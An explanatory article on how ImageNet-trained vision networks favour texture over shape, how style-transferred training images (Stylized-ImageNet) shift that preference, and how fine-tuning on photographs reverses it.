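# Retraining vision models on style-transferred images to shift them from texture to shape

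## What do shape and texture mean, and how is a network's preference measured?

Texture bias is the tendency of an image classifier, a program that assigns a category to a picture, to follow an object's surface pattern rather than its form when the two suggest different categories. Shape bias is the opposite tendency. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured both by giving people and neural networks the same ambiguous pictures to name. People almost always went by form, while standard networks mostly went by surface pattern. The same group then repainted the networks' training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings and trained one of the architectures on the result. The retrained network mostly went by form. It is unclear whether it developed new detectors for contours or uses much the same detectors as before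 in different proportions.

### Convolutional networks and ImageNet

All the classifiers in that study were convolutional networks. Such a network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Its first layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned weights, say 7 by 7 pixels across the three colours, that slide over the picture. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and replaces any negative sum with zero. The results form a map, called a channel, of where the picture matches the filter. Researchers who treat a channel as a detector for something call it a unit.

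Each later layer slides its filters over the channels of the layer below in the same way. Most networks also shrink the maps every few layers, so a value high in the network depends on a larger patch of the picture than a value near the bottom. The patch a value depends on is called its receptive field. The last layer turns the top channels into one score per category.

A network learns its filters from labelled pictures. Its weights usually start out random, and training passes the pictures through the network and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the correct label more probable. The filters it learns depend on the architecture, the pictures, and to some extent the random starting weights.

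The standard training pictures come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its 2012 training set holds 1.3 million of them in 1,000 categories. Many of the categories are narrow, and well over a hundred are kinds of dog. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the network scores the correct category highest. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct category is among the five highest-scoring. ResNet-50, the main architecture in the retraining work, has 50 layers arranged in blocks, and each block adds its output to its own input. Trained on ImageNet, it reaches 76.1% top-1 and 92.9% top-5 accuracy. AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are older architectures that appear in many of the same comparisons.

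### Two definitions

Geirhos and colleagues define an object's shape as the set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form. These include both the silhouette, which is the object's bounding contour, and the contours inside it, such as the edge of a car door.

A texture is an image region with spatially stationary statistics, which means that the statistics are the same everywhere in it. Elephant skin is a texture because one patch looks much like the next. A single bottle is not a texture, because its statistics change from neck to base, but a shelf crammed with bottles is one, because any sizeable patch holds roughly the same mixture of necks, labels and glass. Geirhos and colleagues needed to count repeated objects as textures so that man-made objects could have one. This affects their results, because a "bottle texture" still contains small bottle shapes.

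Local shape is the form of an object's small parts, and global shape is the overall arrangement of its contours. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested the two separately in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. When they disrupted the global shape of pictures but kept the local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the local contours but kept the global shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the pictures correctly. A network can therefore use contours without using the form of the whole object.

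### Evidence for shape and evidence for texture

Before these experiments, many researchers assumed that convolutional networks assemble edges into parts and parts into objects. Pictures of the networks' features supported this. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found the nine strongest activations of a channel in a trained network similar to AlexNet, then ran each one backwards through the layers to recover the pixel pattern that had caused it. Second-layer channels responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, third-layer channels to textures such as mesh, and fourth-layer channels to dog faces and birds' legs. In the fifth layer, the patterns covered whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varying poses, but one channel responded to the grass behind the objects. A channel that responds to dog faces might be matching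 eyes and fur regardless of their arrangement, so the pictures show that the network has detectors for parts but not what those detectors measure.

A second piece of evidence came from developmental psychology, where "shape bias" first described how children extend a new word to objects of the same shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied the children's task to Inception, an ImageNet-trained network. Each trial used three photographs, for instance a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo, and tested which of the other two had features closer to those of the silver fork. The network matched by shape in 68% of trials on photographs from a psychology laboratory and in 97% on a set collected from the web. These trials set shape against colour, not texture. The bias also varied with the network's random starting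 weights, which complicates comparisons between two networks. Across 15 copies of Inception that differed only in those weights, the bias on the laboratory photographs averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.05, although all 15 classified ImageNet about equally well.

In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) tested networks on photographic negatives, which reverse brightness but keep every contour in place. One network classified 79.7% of normal images correctly but 38.7% of negatives. Training on both normal and negative images raised accuracy on negatives to 78.5%. They concluded that convolutional networks have no intrinsic shape bias, because networks with similar accuracy on normal images could differ this widely on negatives.

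Early evidence that networks rely on texture came from work on generating synthetic textures. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) described a picture by recording, for every pair of channels in a layer, how strongly the two respond at the same places, summed over the whole picture. The sum discards all information about position. They then trained a linear classifier on these sums from a late layer of VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16. It reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, against 88.6% for the full network, so almost all the information the network needed to name the object remained after the layout was discarded.

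That result does not rule out the use of layout, since a late channel has a large receptive field and may already encode much of the layout before the summing. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, addressed this by building a network that cannot use layout beyond a fixed distance. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1-by-1 filters replace many of the 3-by-3 ones, limiting receptive fields to 33, 17 or 9 pixels on a side, depending on the version. The network scores each small patch for each category and averages the scores over the picture. It ignores where a patch lies and what surrounds it, so five loose wheels would be stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle. BagNet still reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy with 33-pixel patches and 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, with 17-pixel patches.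 It recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold their catch up for the camera.

BagNets show that small patches are enough to classify ImageNet pictures, but the evidence that ordinary networks also work this way was mixed. Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures with a texture-synthesis method that keeps local patterns and destroys the global arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the task much harder. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for texture, because the method builds each scrambled picture to match VGG's own internal statistics. They also masked several patches of a picture, first one at a time and then together, to see whether the effects added up, as they must in a BagNet. In VGG-16 they nearly did for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but in deeper networks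 such as ResNet-50, distant parts of the picture interacted more.

Line drawings are the reverse case, with contours and hardly any texture. *On the Performance of GoogLeNet and AlexNet Applied to Sketches* (Ballester and Araujo, 2016) tested both networks on 80 crowd-sourced sketches of each of nine subjects. AlexNet had "safety pin" among its ten most probable answers for 79 of the 80 aeroplanes, and GoogLeNet had "hook, claw" among its ten for all 80. The top-ten lists for cats, trucks and frogs were similar. The networks evidently matched the thin dark lines to ImageNet objects that consist of thin dark lines. However, a convolutional network that other researchers had trained on sketches scored 74.9% on the full collection, slightly above people's 73.1%, so convolutional networks can learn to recognise sketches.

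### The cue-conflict test

A network that fails on sketches may not use contours, or the sketches may be too unlike its training images. Geirhos and colleagues met this ambiguity in their preliminary experiments. Their four networks recognised nearly all of the object photographs in colour and in greyscale. Accuracy fell well below the human level when the researchers blacked in the objects to make silhouettes, and fell further when they reduced them to edge drawings. Networks tend to do badly after any large change in image statistics, so these drops did not show how much shape mattered. The researchers wanted images that kept the statistics of natural images but in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

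They began with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car, bottle and elephant, and 48 texture photographs, three per category. They kept only photographs that all four networks classified correctly, because a network that cannot recognise a texture by itself could never favour it over a shape. They then merged object photographs with texture photographs using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the textures and colours of another. The best-known result is a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made five merged pictures for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture categories, 1,280 in total. The analysis leaves out the 80 whose shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture, because nothing in them conflicts. The other 1,200 are the cue-conflict images.

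Ten people took the test in a dark cabin. Each trial began with a fixation square for 300 milliseconds. The picture then appeared for 300 milliseconds according to the main text, or 200 according to the appendix, followed by a noise pattern for 200 milliseconds. The noise was meant to cut short any feedback processing in the visual system, making the comparison fairer to networks in which signals run only forwards. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. They received neutral instructions: "There is no right or wrong answer, we are interested in your subjective impression."

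The networks received the same pictures. They choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the researchers used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, to map each answer to one of the 16 categories. For example, "tabby cat" counts as "cat".

Every answer then falls under one of three headings: the category of the shape, the category of the texture, or neither. Shape bias uses the first two counts only:

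$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network gives 150 shape answers, 530 texture answers and 520 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 150/680, or 22%, and 43% of the images are excluded from the calculation. A program that guessed at random among the 16 categories would have a shape bias of 50%, because it would match the shape and the texture equally often, and seven in eight images would be excluded. Shape bias therefore measures how often answers match the shape rather than the texture, among those that match one of them. This differs from reliance, which is how much accuracy falls when a cue is removed, and later critics of the test have emphasized the difference.

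### Results for people and for ImageNet-trained networks

| | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

The percentages cover only answers that matched either the picture's shape or its texture. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks, which Geirhos and colleagues attribute to the random pairing of objects with textures. All four networks favoured texture, but by very different margins, and AlexNet was not far from an even split. Much deeper, wider and more compact networks also favoured texture, as did a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a separate photograph collection, so the preference is not specific to ImageNet.

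Neutral instructions leave some doubt about the human figure, because people might be able to use either cue and simply take "object" to mean shape. Two more groups of ten saw the same pictures with explicit instructions. Those told to ignore texture and click the shape answered almost exactly as the neutral group had. Those told to ignore shape and click the texture still gave a large share of shape answers. So when people see a picture this briefly, their preference for shape is hard to switch off and depends little on the wording of the task.

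The size of the networks' bias depends more on how researchers combine the conflicting shapes and textures. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues cut silhouettes out of texture photographs, so that the outline of one object enclosed the surface of another. People again favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker. Baker and colleagues had used nearly the same design with VGG-19 and 40 pictures. The network rated the texture's category as more probable in 23 pictures and the shape's category in 17. Shape came out ahead for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. Most of these probabilities were low. The network's first choice was the correct shape in five pictures and the correct texture in four, so the comparison for the other 31 is between two categories it did not choose.

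### Changing only the data

These scores describe trained networks but don't show where the bias comes from. It could come from the architecture, for instance from the small size of the filters, or from the training photographs. Biologists faced a similar problem with the cat's visual cortex, where different neurons respond to lines of different orientations. They approached it with controlled-rearing experiments, in which they controlled what young animals saw.

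Blakemore and Cooper (1970), in *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment*, kept two kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, which each spent inside a cylinder painted with stripes of a single orientation. After almost 300 hours of stripes over the first five months of life, they found no neurons in either animal that responded to lines at right angles to those it had seen, whereas a normal cat has neurons for every orientation. Since the stripes were the intended difference, the missing responses suggested that experience was the cause.

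*A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex* sets out two hypotheses for how experience produced this effect. Under the instruction hypothesis, the view Blakemore and Cooper took, neurons that began with other preferences change their tuning to match the stripes. Under the selection hypothesis, neurons tuned to the unseen orientations keep their tuning but respond less. Later recordings by Stryker and colleagues gave the selection hypothesis some support, since many neurons in their stripe-reared cats had become unresponsive or unselective. *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence*, a review of how visual experience shapes the cortex, reports that ferrets reared in darkness also have orientation tuning, so the effect of stripes doesn't show that vision creates the tuning in the first place.

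Retraining a network on altered pictures follows the same logic with better control. The experimenter changes only the images and keeps the architecture, labels and training procedure fixed. If the preference for texture then disappears, the architecture did not force it. Selection and instruction are again rival explanations, because a higher shape-bias score could come from old filters whose output now carries more weight (selection) or from new filters (instruction). The experimenter can read out every filter in both networks, whereas the physiologist samples only a few dozen neurons. The networks' starting weights also affect the comparison. Ritter and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights differ somewhat even when trained on identical data. A network that starts from weights already trained on photographs is like a kitten raised normally before it sees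 the stripes.

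## How does style transfer remove texture from a training set?

A controlled-rearing experiment on texture needs training images in which contours still predict the category but surface patterns no longer do. Geirhos and colleagues made such images with style transfer, which combines the layout of a content image with the textures and colours of a style image. They used a slow method for the 1,280 test images and a fast one for the 1.3 million training photographs. Both methods measure texture using the channels of VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet, so they replace texture as those channels measure it.

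### The Gram matrix

The slow method builds on the summed channel products that Gatys and colleagues used to generate synthetic textures. Write $F_{ik}$ for the value of channel $i$ at position $k$ in some layer. The layer's Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of channels $i$ and $j$:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

An entry is large when two channels respond strongly at the same positions. Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to the colour orange. Their entry is large for a tiger's flank, where they respond together, and small for a picture of a zebra beside a heap of oranges, where both respond strongly but in different places.

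Rearranging the positions in the same way for every channel leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. If one channel has the values 2, 0, 3, 0 at four positions and another has 1, 0, 4, 0, their entry in the matrix is 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 14. Reversing both lists gives 14 again. The Gram matrix therefore suits a definition of texture as statistics that are the same everywhere in a region.

Some spatial arrangement still survives because each value reflects the layout within a patch of the picture. When Gatys and colleagues generated an image from the Gram matrices of an ordinary photograph, it kept the arrangement within small regions but not across the whole picture. Matching deeper layers preserved the arrangement within larger regions. The picture's borders also preserve some information about position. A yellow box near the bottom left corner of a source picture reappeared near the same corner of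 the synthetic one because some VGG-19 channels respond only along the image's borders.

### Iterative style transfer

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, turned this description of texture into a way of repainting photographs. Their method starts from an image of random pixels and passes it through VGG-19, then measures how far it is from the content image and from the style image. The content error compares channel values position by position in one fairly deep layer, where $P_{ik}$ are the values for the content image:

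$$L_{\text{content}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k}\left(F_{ik}-P_{ik}\right)^2$$

The style error instead adds up the squared differences between the new image's Gram matrices and the style image's in five layers, from the first to one near the top. The method then calculates how each pixel affects a weighted sum of the two errors, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeats this hundreds of times. Unlike in ordinary training, the network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

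Only the content error depends on position, so the finished image has the photograph's layout with the colours and local structures of the artwork. Usually no image matches both the photograph's content and the artwork's style exactly. If style is weighted heavily, the result looks like a scrambled version of the artwork and hardly shows the photograph, while a heavy weight on content keeps the photograph clear but matches the style less well. Gatys and colleagues conclude that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled".

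### AdaIN

The fast method replaces the Gram matrix with simpler statistics. Li, Wang and colleagues had shown why this might work in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017). They treated the channel values at each position as one sample, so a 14 by 14 map yields 196 samples, and proved that matching Gram matrices is a way of making two images' samples follow similar distributions. Other ways of matching distributions should then transfer style too. They tried matching only each channel's mean and standard deviation, with reasonable results.

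Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, imposed those two statistics directly, without a search over pixels. Their operation, AdaIN, takes a channel's values $x$ for the photograph and $y$ for the painting, and computes

$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all positions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Consider a channel with the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 at four positions. Its mean is 4 and its standard deviation 2.24. If the same channel has mean 10 and standard deviation 1 for the painting, then AdaIN subtracts 4 from each value, divides by 2.24, multiplies by 1 and adds 10. The results are about 8.66, 9.55, 10.45 and 11.34. The position with the highest value still has the highest value, and the spacing between values keeps its proportions, but the mean and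 standard deviation are now the painting's. If the channel detects a kind of brushstroke, its average response is now as strong as in the painting, while the places where it responds most are still those of the photograph.

The full method has three stages. The lower layers of VGG-19 convert the photograph and the painting into channels, AdaIN adjusts every channel of the photograph, and a second network, the decoder, turns the adjusted channels back into a picture. Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on roughly 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect by mixing the original channels with the adjusted ones:

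$$T = g\big((1-\alpha)\,f(c) + \alpha\,\text{AdaIN}(f(c),f(s))\big)$$

Here $c$ is the photograph, $s$ the painting, $f$ the VGG-19 layers and $g$ the decoder. At $\alpha = 0$ the decoder approximately reconstructs the photograph, and at $\alpha = 1$ it uses only the restyled channels. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the four example values would be about 4.83, 6.28, 7.72 and 9.17.

AdaIN matches far fewer statistics than Gram-matrix methods do. The mean and standard deviation of a channel fix its entry on the matrix's diagonal, where the channel is paired with itself, but don't determine the entries for pairs of different channels. For a layer of 512 channels, AdaIN matches 1,024 numbers, whereas the Gram matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. *In the light of feature distributions* (2021), which compares style-transfer methods in these terms, notes that differences in higher-order statistics remain after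 AdaIN. These include correlations between channels, which AdaIN's shifting and rescaling don't alter. If stripes and orange went together in the photograph, they still go together to the same degree in the adjusted channels. AdaIN therefore changes how strongly each local pattern appears overall but preserves some of the photograph's regularities.

AdaIN can also degrade contours. If a channel hardly varies across the painting, $\sigma(y)$ is close to zero, so AdaIN makes that channel nearly constant. The channel then loses any outline it traced in the photograph, and only other channels can preserve that outline.

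### How Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet

To make Stylized-ImageNet (SIN), Geirhos and colleagues ran AdaIN with $\alpha = 1$ on all of ImageNet's training and validation photographs. The styles came from Painter by Numbers, a collection of 79,434 paintings on Kaggle. They left out paintings smaller than 224 by 224 pixels, cropped the rest to the largest possible square and shrank them to that size. For every photograph, they drew a painting at random, with replacement, and applied its style once, keeping the photograph's label. Each painting was used for about 16 training photographs on average, and the 1,300 or so photographs in a typical category received nearly as many different styles.

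Style transfer "removes" texture in the sense that it makes texture uninformative about the label. The repainted pictures are still full of texture, much of it more conspicuous than the original. But a painting's brushwork is equally likely to cover a lemur or a teapot, so learning to recognise it doesn't help a network predict the label. Geirhos and colleagues describe texture in SIN as a nuisance factor.

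They had made the cue-conflict images with the iterative method, but they used AdaIN here for two reasons. One was speed. In Huang and Belongie's measurements on a 256-pixel image, the iterative method took about 14.2 seconds and AdaIN took 0.027 seconds, including the time to process the painting. At those speeds, one graphics processor would take about seven months to process 1.3 million photographs with the iterative method and about ten hours with AdaIN.

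The other reason was to keep the test independent of the training. If the same technique had produced both sets, a network might have scored well on the cue-conflict images just by adapting to that technique's peculiarities. Using two techniques reduces this risk, and so does using different styles, which come from paintings for the training images and from photographs of textures such as elephant skin for the test images. The separation isn't complete, because both techniques manipulate channel statistics of VGG-19 and may share distortions that come from it. Geirhos and colleagues also made control pictures by cutting silhouettes out of texture photographs, and these avoid the overlap because they involve no style transfer.

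### How much local information remains

If style transfer makes texture uninformative, a network that sees only small patches should do badly on SIN. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by training BagNets on SIN with the same settings as the ordinary ResNet-50, starting each network from weights trained on ImageNet. The table gives top-5 accuracy on validation images of the same kind as the training images.

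| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet (%) | Trained and tested on SIN (%) | SIN accuracy as a share of ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 | 14 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 | 36 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 | 57 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 | 85 |

Networks limited to nine-pixel patches rank the correct category among their top five for 70% of photographs but only 10% of style-transferred images. Seeing more of the image also helps far more on SIN, where the full ResNet-50 beats the 33-pixel BagNet by 30.1 percentage points, compared with 6.5 on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues take these results as a clear sign that SIN removes local texture cues and forces a network to integrate information over long distances.

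That conclusion is too strong for the 33-pixel BagNet. Its top-5 accuracy is 48.9%, compared with 0.5% for guessing, so patches covering about 2% of the picture still carry a lot of information about the category. Some of this information may be original texture, since AdaIN leaves correlations between channels intact. Much of it is probably local shape, because style transfer repaints a feature such as a beak but keeps its outline. A 33-pixel patch has room for an eye, a beak or a stretch of outline, and Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets trained on photographs use such features. Most of the evidence in their heatmaps lay around the shapes of objects. The networks detected flamingos by their beaks and bridegrooms by the transition from suit to neck, and they mistook cucumber slices for a Granny Smith apple because the edges looked alike.

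The 33-pixel BagNet trained on photographs reached only 4.2% on SIN, so the combination of patch cues that works for photographs fails almost entirely after repainting. The one trained on SIN reached 53.0% on photographs, slightly more than on SIN itself. The cues it learned must therefore be present in photographs too and can't just be by-products of repainting, although its ImageNet starting weights may have contributed to that score.

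The results do not show how ResNet-50 gains its extra 30 points. It might use the global arrangement of contours, or parts somewhat larger than 33 pixels without regard to how they fit together. Seeing more of the image could also help a network estimate the overall style and discount that style when interpreting each patch. A network trained on SIN can't reach high accuracy from small patches, but it can still recognise many of the pictures from local shape alone.

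### What else repainting changes

Stylization changes the link between texture and label, but it also changes several other properties of the pictures. In a clean controlled-rearing experiment, the two sets of pictures would differ only in that link.

Style transfer changes colour along with texture, because the channel statistics capture both. Lemons in SIN are seldom yellow and grass is seldom green, so colour is also a poor cue to an object's class during training. Huang and Belongie describe a variant that keeps the photograph's colours by first recolouring the painting to match, but Geirhos and colleagues do not report using it. The loss of colour cues could therefore contribute to any preference for shape that a network acquires from SIN.

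Style transfer also removes fine detail, whichever painting supplies the style. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge showed in their work on artistic style that a photograph can be reconstructed almost perfectly from the first three blocks of VGG-19's layers, but that the detailed pixel information is gone by the fourth. AdaIN's first stage ends at the start of that fourth block, so its decoder has to generate the fine detail itself. This may partly explain the collapse in the 9-pixel BagNet's accuracy, since a patch that small contains little besides fine detail.

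Style transfer adds detail from the paintings. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings cause SIN to over-represent high spatial frequencies, meaning rapid changes in brightness over short distances. Brushstrokes have edges, and some of these cross the object or run alongside its outline. A network trained on SIN has to separate object contours from many irrelevant ones, which may be a useful skill but is different from learning to ignore texture. Repainting can also blur or bend the objects' own contours. In his notes to the published code, Geirhos describes global shapes as remaining "(more or less) intact".

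AdaIN restyles the background along with the object, because it uses one mean and one standard deviation per channel for the whole picture. An animal whose fur made it stand out from the grass may be harder to distinguish once both consist of similar strokes. Separating object from background is less demanding in the cue-conflict images, because their objects come from photographs with white backgrounds.

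Finally, the training set becomes more varied. Tens of thousands of palettes and brush techniques expose a network to a much wider range of appearances than photographs do, which can help it with unfamiliar images whether or not it uses shape. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) built altered datasets from 20 ImageNet categories to separate the effects of these changes. One dataset takes its styles from other ImageNet photographs instead of paintings, so the images are restyled but don't look painted. Others start from edge maps, which contain outlines but no photographic texture. Mummadi and colleagues list natural-image statistics among the things that SIN preserves and stylized edge maps lack, which agrees with the evidence that AdaIN leaves some of the original texture behind.

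### Texture in networks and texture as people see it

Researchers who compare networks with people assume that "texture" means roughly the same for both. There is good evidence that channel statistics capture much of what people see in a texture. When Gatys and colleagues matched Gram matrices in all layers up to the fourth pooling stage of VGG-19, the synthetic textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals, except for some very regular patterns such as brick walls. The method did not work on a VGG network with random weights, so its success depends on filters the network learned from photographs.

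Two pictures with the same Gram matrices may look alike to people, but two pictures that people call "woven" often have very different Gram matrices. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 ImageNet-trained networks on 5,640 texture photographs that people had sorted into 47 classes with names such as "striped", "woven" and "blotchy". For each network, a clustering program divided the photographs into 47 groups by the similarity of their Gram matrices. Perfect agreement with the human classes would have yielded about 5.5 bits of information about them, and the best networks yielded about 2.7. This shortfall doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a classifier trained on the human labels might extract more from the same matrices. The classes also reflect both vocabulary and vision,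 and a picture can be both striped and woven.

A direct test of perception suggests the same. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026), 51 people looked at three grey textures for 200 milliseconds and picked the odd one out. Two came from the same source, such as natural photographs, and the third from another, such as a texture-synthesis program. The researchers compared the results with the internal responses of VGG-19 and of three vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and use information from all the patches to process each one. The transformers' responses predicted people's performance better than VGG-19's did. This is only indirect evidence about style transfer, because the researchers used the outputs of VGG-19's layers and not the Gram matrices that iterative style transfer computes from them. The textures also all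 came from a single class, "braided".

The "texture" in these experiments therefore only approximates what people see, and the approximation is rougher for judging which textures belong together than for reproducing a single texture. This matters most for the cue-conflict test, where people and networks classify the same images and the researchers interpret both sets of answers in the same terms. It matters less for training on SIN. ResNet-50 and VGG-19 are both convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, so the statistics that AdaIN scrambles are probably close to those that a ResNet-50 would otherwise use, whether or not people would call them texture.

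## What happens to a network trained on stylized images?

A ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on SIN had a shape bias of 81% on the cue-conflict test, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on photographs. In many of the 16 categories, it chose the shape almost as often as people did. Training on SIN also shifted AlexNet and VGG-16 toward shape. On silhouettes cut out of texture photographs, the SIN-trained ResNet-50 again gave more shape answers than the ImageNet-trained one. Geirhos and colleagues consider these results harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly distinct in those images.

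The SIN-trained network was much less accurate on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by also training on photographs, but the resulting networks had little or none of the extra shape bias.

### Four versions of ResNet-50

Geirhos and colleagues compared four networks with identical architectures:

- The ImageNet-trained network is the standard one that comes with PyTorch, a software library for neural networks.
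- The SIN-trained network saw only stylized images, for 60 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set.
- The jointly trained network saw the photographs and their stylized versions as one set of twice the size, for 45 epochs.
- Shape-ResNet started from the jointly trained network's weights and trained on photographs alone for another 60 epochs, with smaller adjustments to the weights. Further training of this kind is called fine-tuning.

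The pictures went through the same preprocessing in every case, and Geirhos notes that SIN can simply replace ImageNet in a training program. The amount of training varied. Counting repeats, training used about 78 million pictures for the SIN-trained network, 117 million for the jointly trained network and 195 million for Shape-ResNet. All three networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so this training was in addition to the standard amount.

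Besides accuracy on ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues measured object detection on the photographs of Pascal VOC 2007, where the task is to draw a rectangle around each object and name it. They built each network into a Faster R-CNN detector, which they trained for seven epochs. The score, mean average precision, is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and lower when it raises more false alarms. A rectangle counts as correct if its overlap with the true rectangle is at least half of the area the two cover together.

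They published a cue-conflict score for the SIN-trained network but not for the jointly trained network or Shape-ResNet. Gavrikov and Keuper later tested all four networks, along with 44 other versions of ResNet-50, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024). The last two columns of the table show their results. Their ImageNet accuracies for the three retrained networks match the original ones to two decimal places, so they evidently tested the same weights. The stylized images in their test come from 16 broad categories, so random guessing would score about 6%.

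| Training | ImageNet top-1 (%) | Pascal VOC detection | Accuracy on stylized images (%) | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 76.13 | 70.7 | 37.12 | 21 |
| SIN only | 60.18 | 70.6 | 90.88 | 81 |
| Both together | 74.59 | 74.0 | 91.00 | 33 |
| Both, then ImageNet (Shape-ResNet) | 76.72 | 75.1 | 45.00 | 20 |

Training on SIN alone lowers ImageNet accuracy by 16 percentage points. Across all their networks, Gavrikov and Keuper found that accuracy on ordinary photographs fell steadily as shape bias rose. Joint training recovers most of those 16 points, and Shape-ResNet scores 0.59 points higher than the standard network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore suggest that SIN is a useful supplement to ImageNet. They report no control network that spent the extra training time on photographs alone, so the small gain could come from longer training.

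The detection scores do not follow shape bias either. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a network that uses shape should be better at detection, because the correct rectangle lines up with the object's outline. But the SIN-trained network, which has by far the highest shape bias, does no better than the ImageNet-trained one, and Shape-ResNet scores best with the lowest shape bias. The SIN-trained network may have gained something from shape and lost as much through its lower accuracy on photographs. Both networks that improved had trained on a mixture of photographs and stylized images, so the more varied pictures or the longer training could explain their gains as well as shape could.

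The jointly trained network recognises stylized images as well as the SIN-trained one does, yet its shape bias is only 33%. A likely reason is that it learned to ignore brushwork but still rely heavily on natural textures such as fur and feathers. The textures in cue-conflict images come from photographs, so they are the kind this network has learned to use. It can therefore recognise an elephant covered in brushstrokes and still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) describes a milder version of the same pattern, in which training with stylized images considerably raised shape bias and accuracy on shape but only marginally lowered accuracy on texture.

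### Fine-tuning on photographs brings the texture preference back

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found the first sign that the shift was reversible, in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. They measured a shape bias of 81.37% for the SIN-trained network. After that network was fine-tuned on ImageNet, 79.7% of the answers that matched either cue followed texture, a shape bias of 20.3%. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 22.2% in their test.

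It is unclear whether the fine-tuned network Chen and colleagues used is Shape-ResNet. They describe theirs as the SIN-trained network after fine-tuning, whereas Shape-ResNet was fine-tuned from the jointly trained one. The name of Shape-ResNet's weights file, which appears in software from Idiap, a Swiss research institute, records 60 epochs of fine-tuning after 45 epochs on the combined set. Chen and colleagues may have used Shape-ResNet and simplified its history. Gavrikov and Keuper tested Shape-ResNet itself and got nearly the same figure.

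Despite its name, Shape-ResNet has no more shape bias than an ordinary ResNet-50. This undercuts the accuracy claim in the original paper's subtitle, "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", because Shape-ResNet is the only one of the three retrained networks that beats the standard network on ImageNet. Its better accuracy and detection scores may still come from training on SIN, but they can't come from a preference for shape that the network no longer has. The robustness results also involve the other two retrained networks, so they need separate treatment.

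Shape-ResNet kept some of the gains from stylized training after fine-tuning. It classifies 45% of Gavrikov and Keuper's stylized images correctly, compared with 37% for the standard network. On a large set of hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet categories, it scores 26.9%, compared with 24.1% for the standard network and 29.7% for the jointly trained network.

*Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) reports a similar result for networks trained on a new task with photographs and then tested on sketches. A ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet reached 36.7% accuracy. One pretrained on both ImageNet and SIN reached 58.7%, but one that was then fine-tuned on ImageNet reached 42.6%, so fine-tuning removed about three quarters of the gain.

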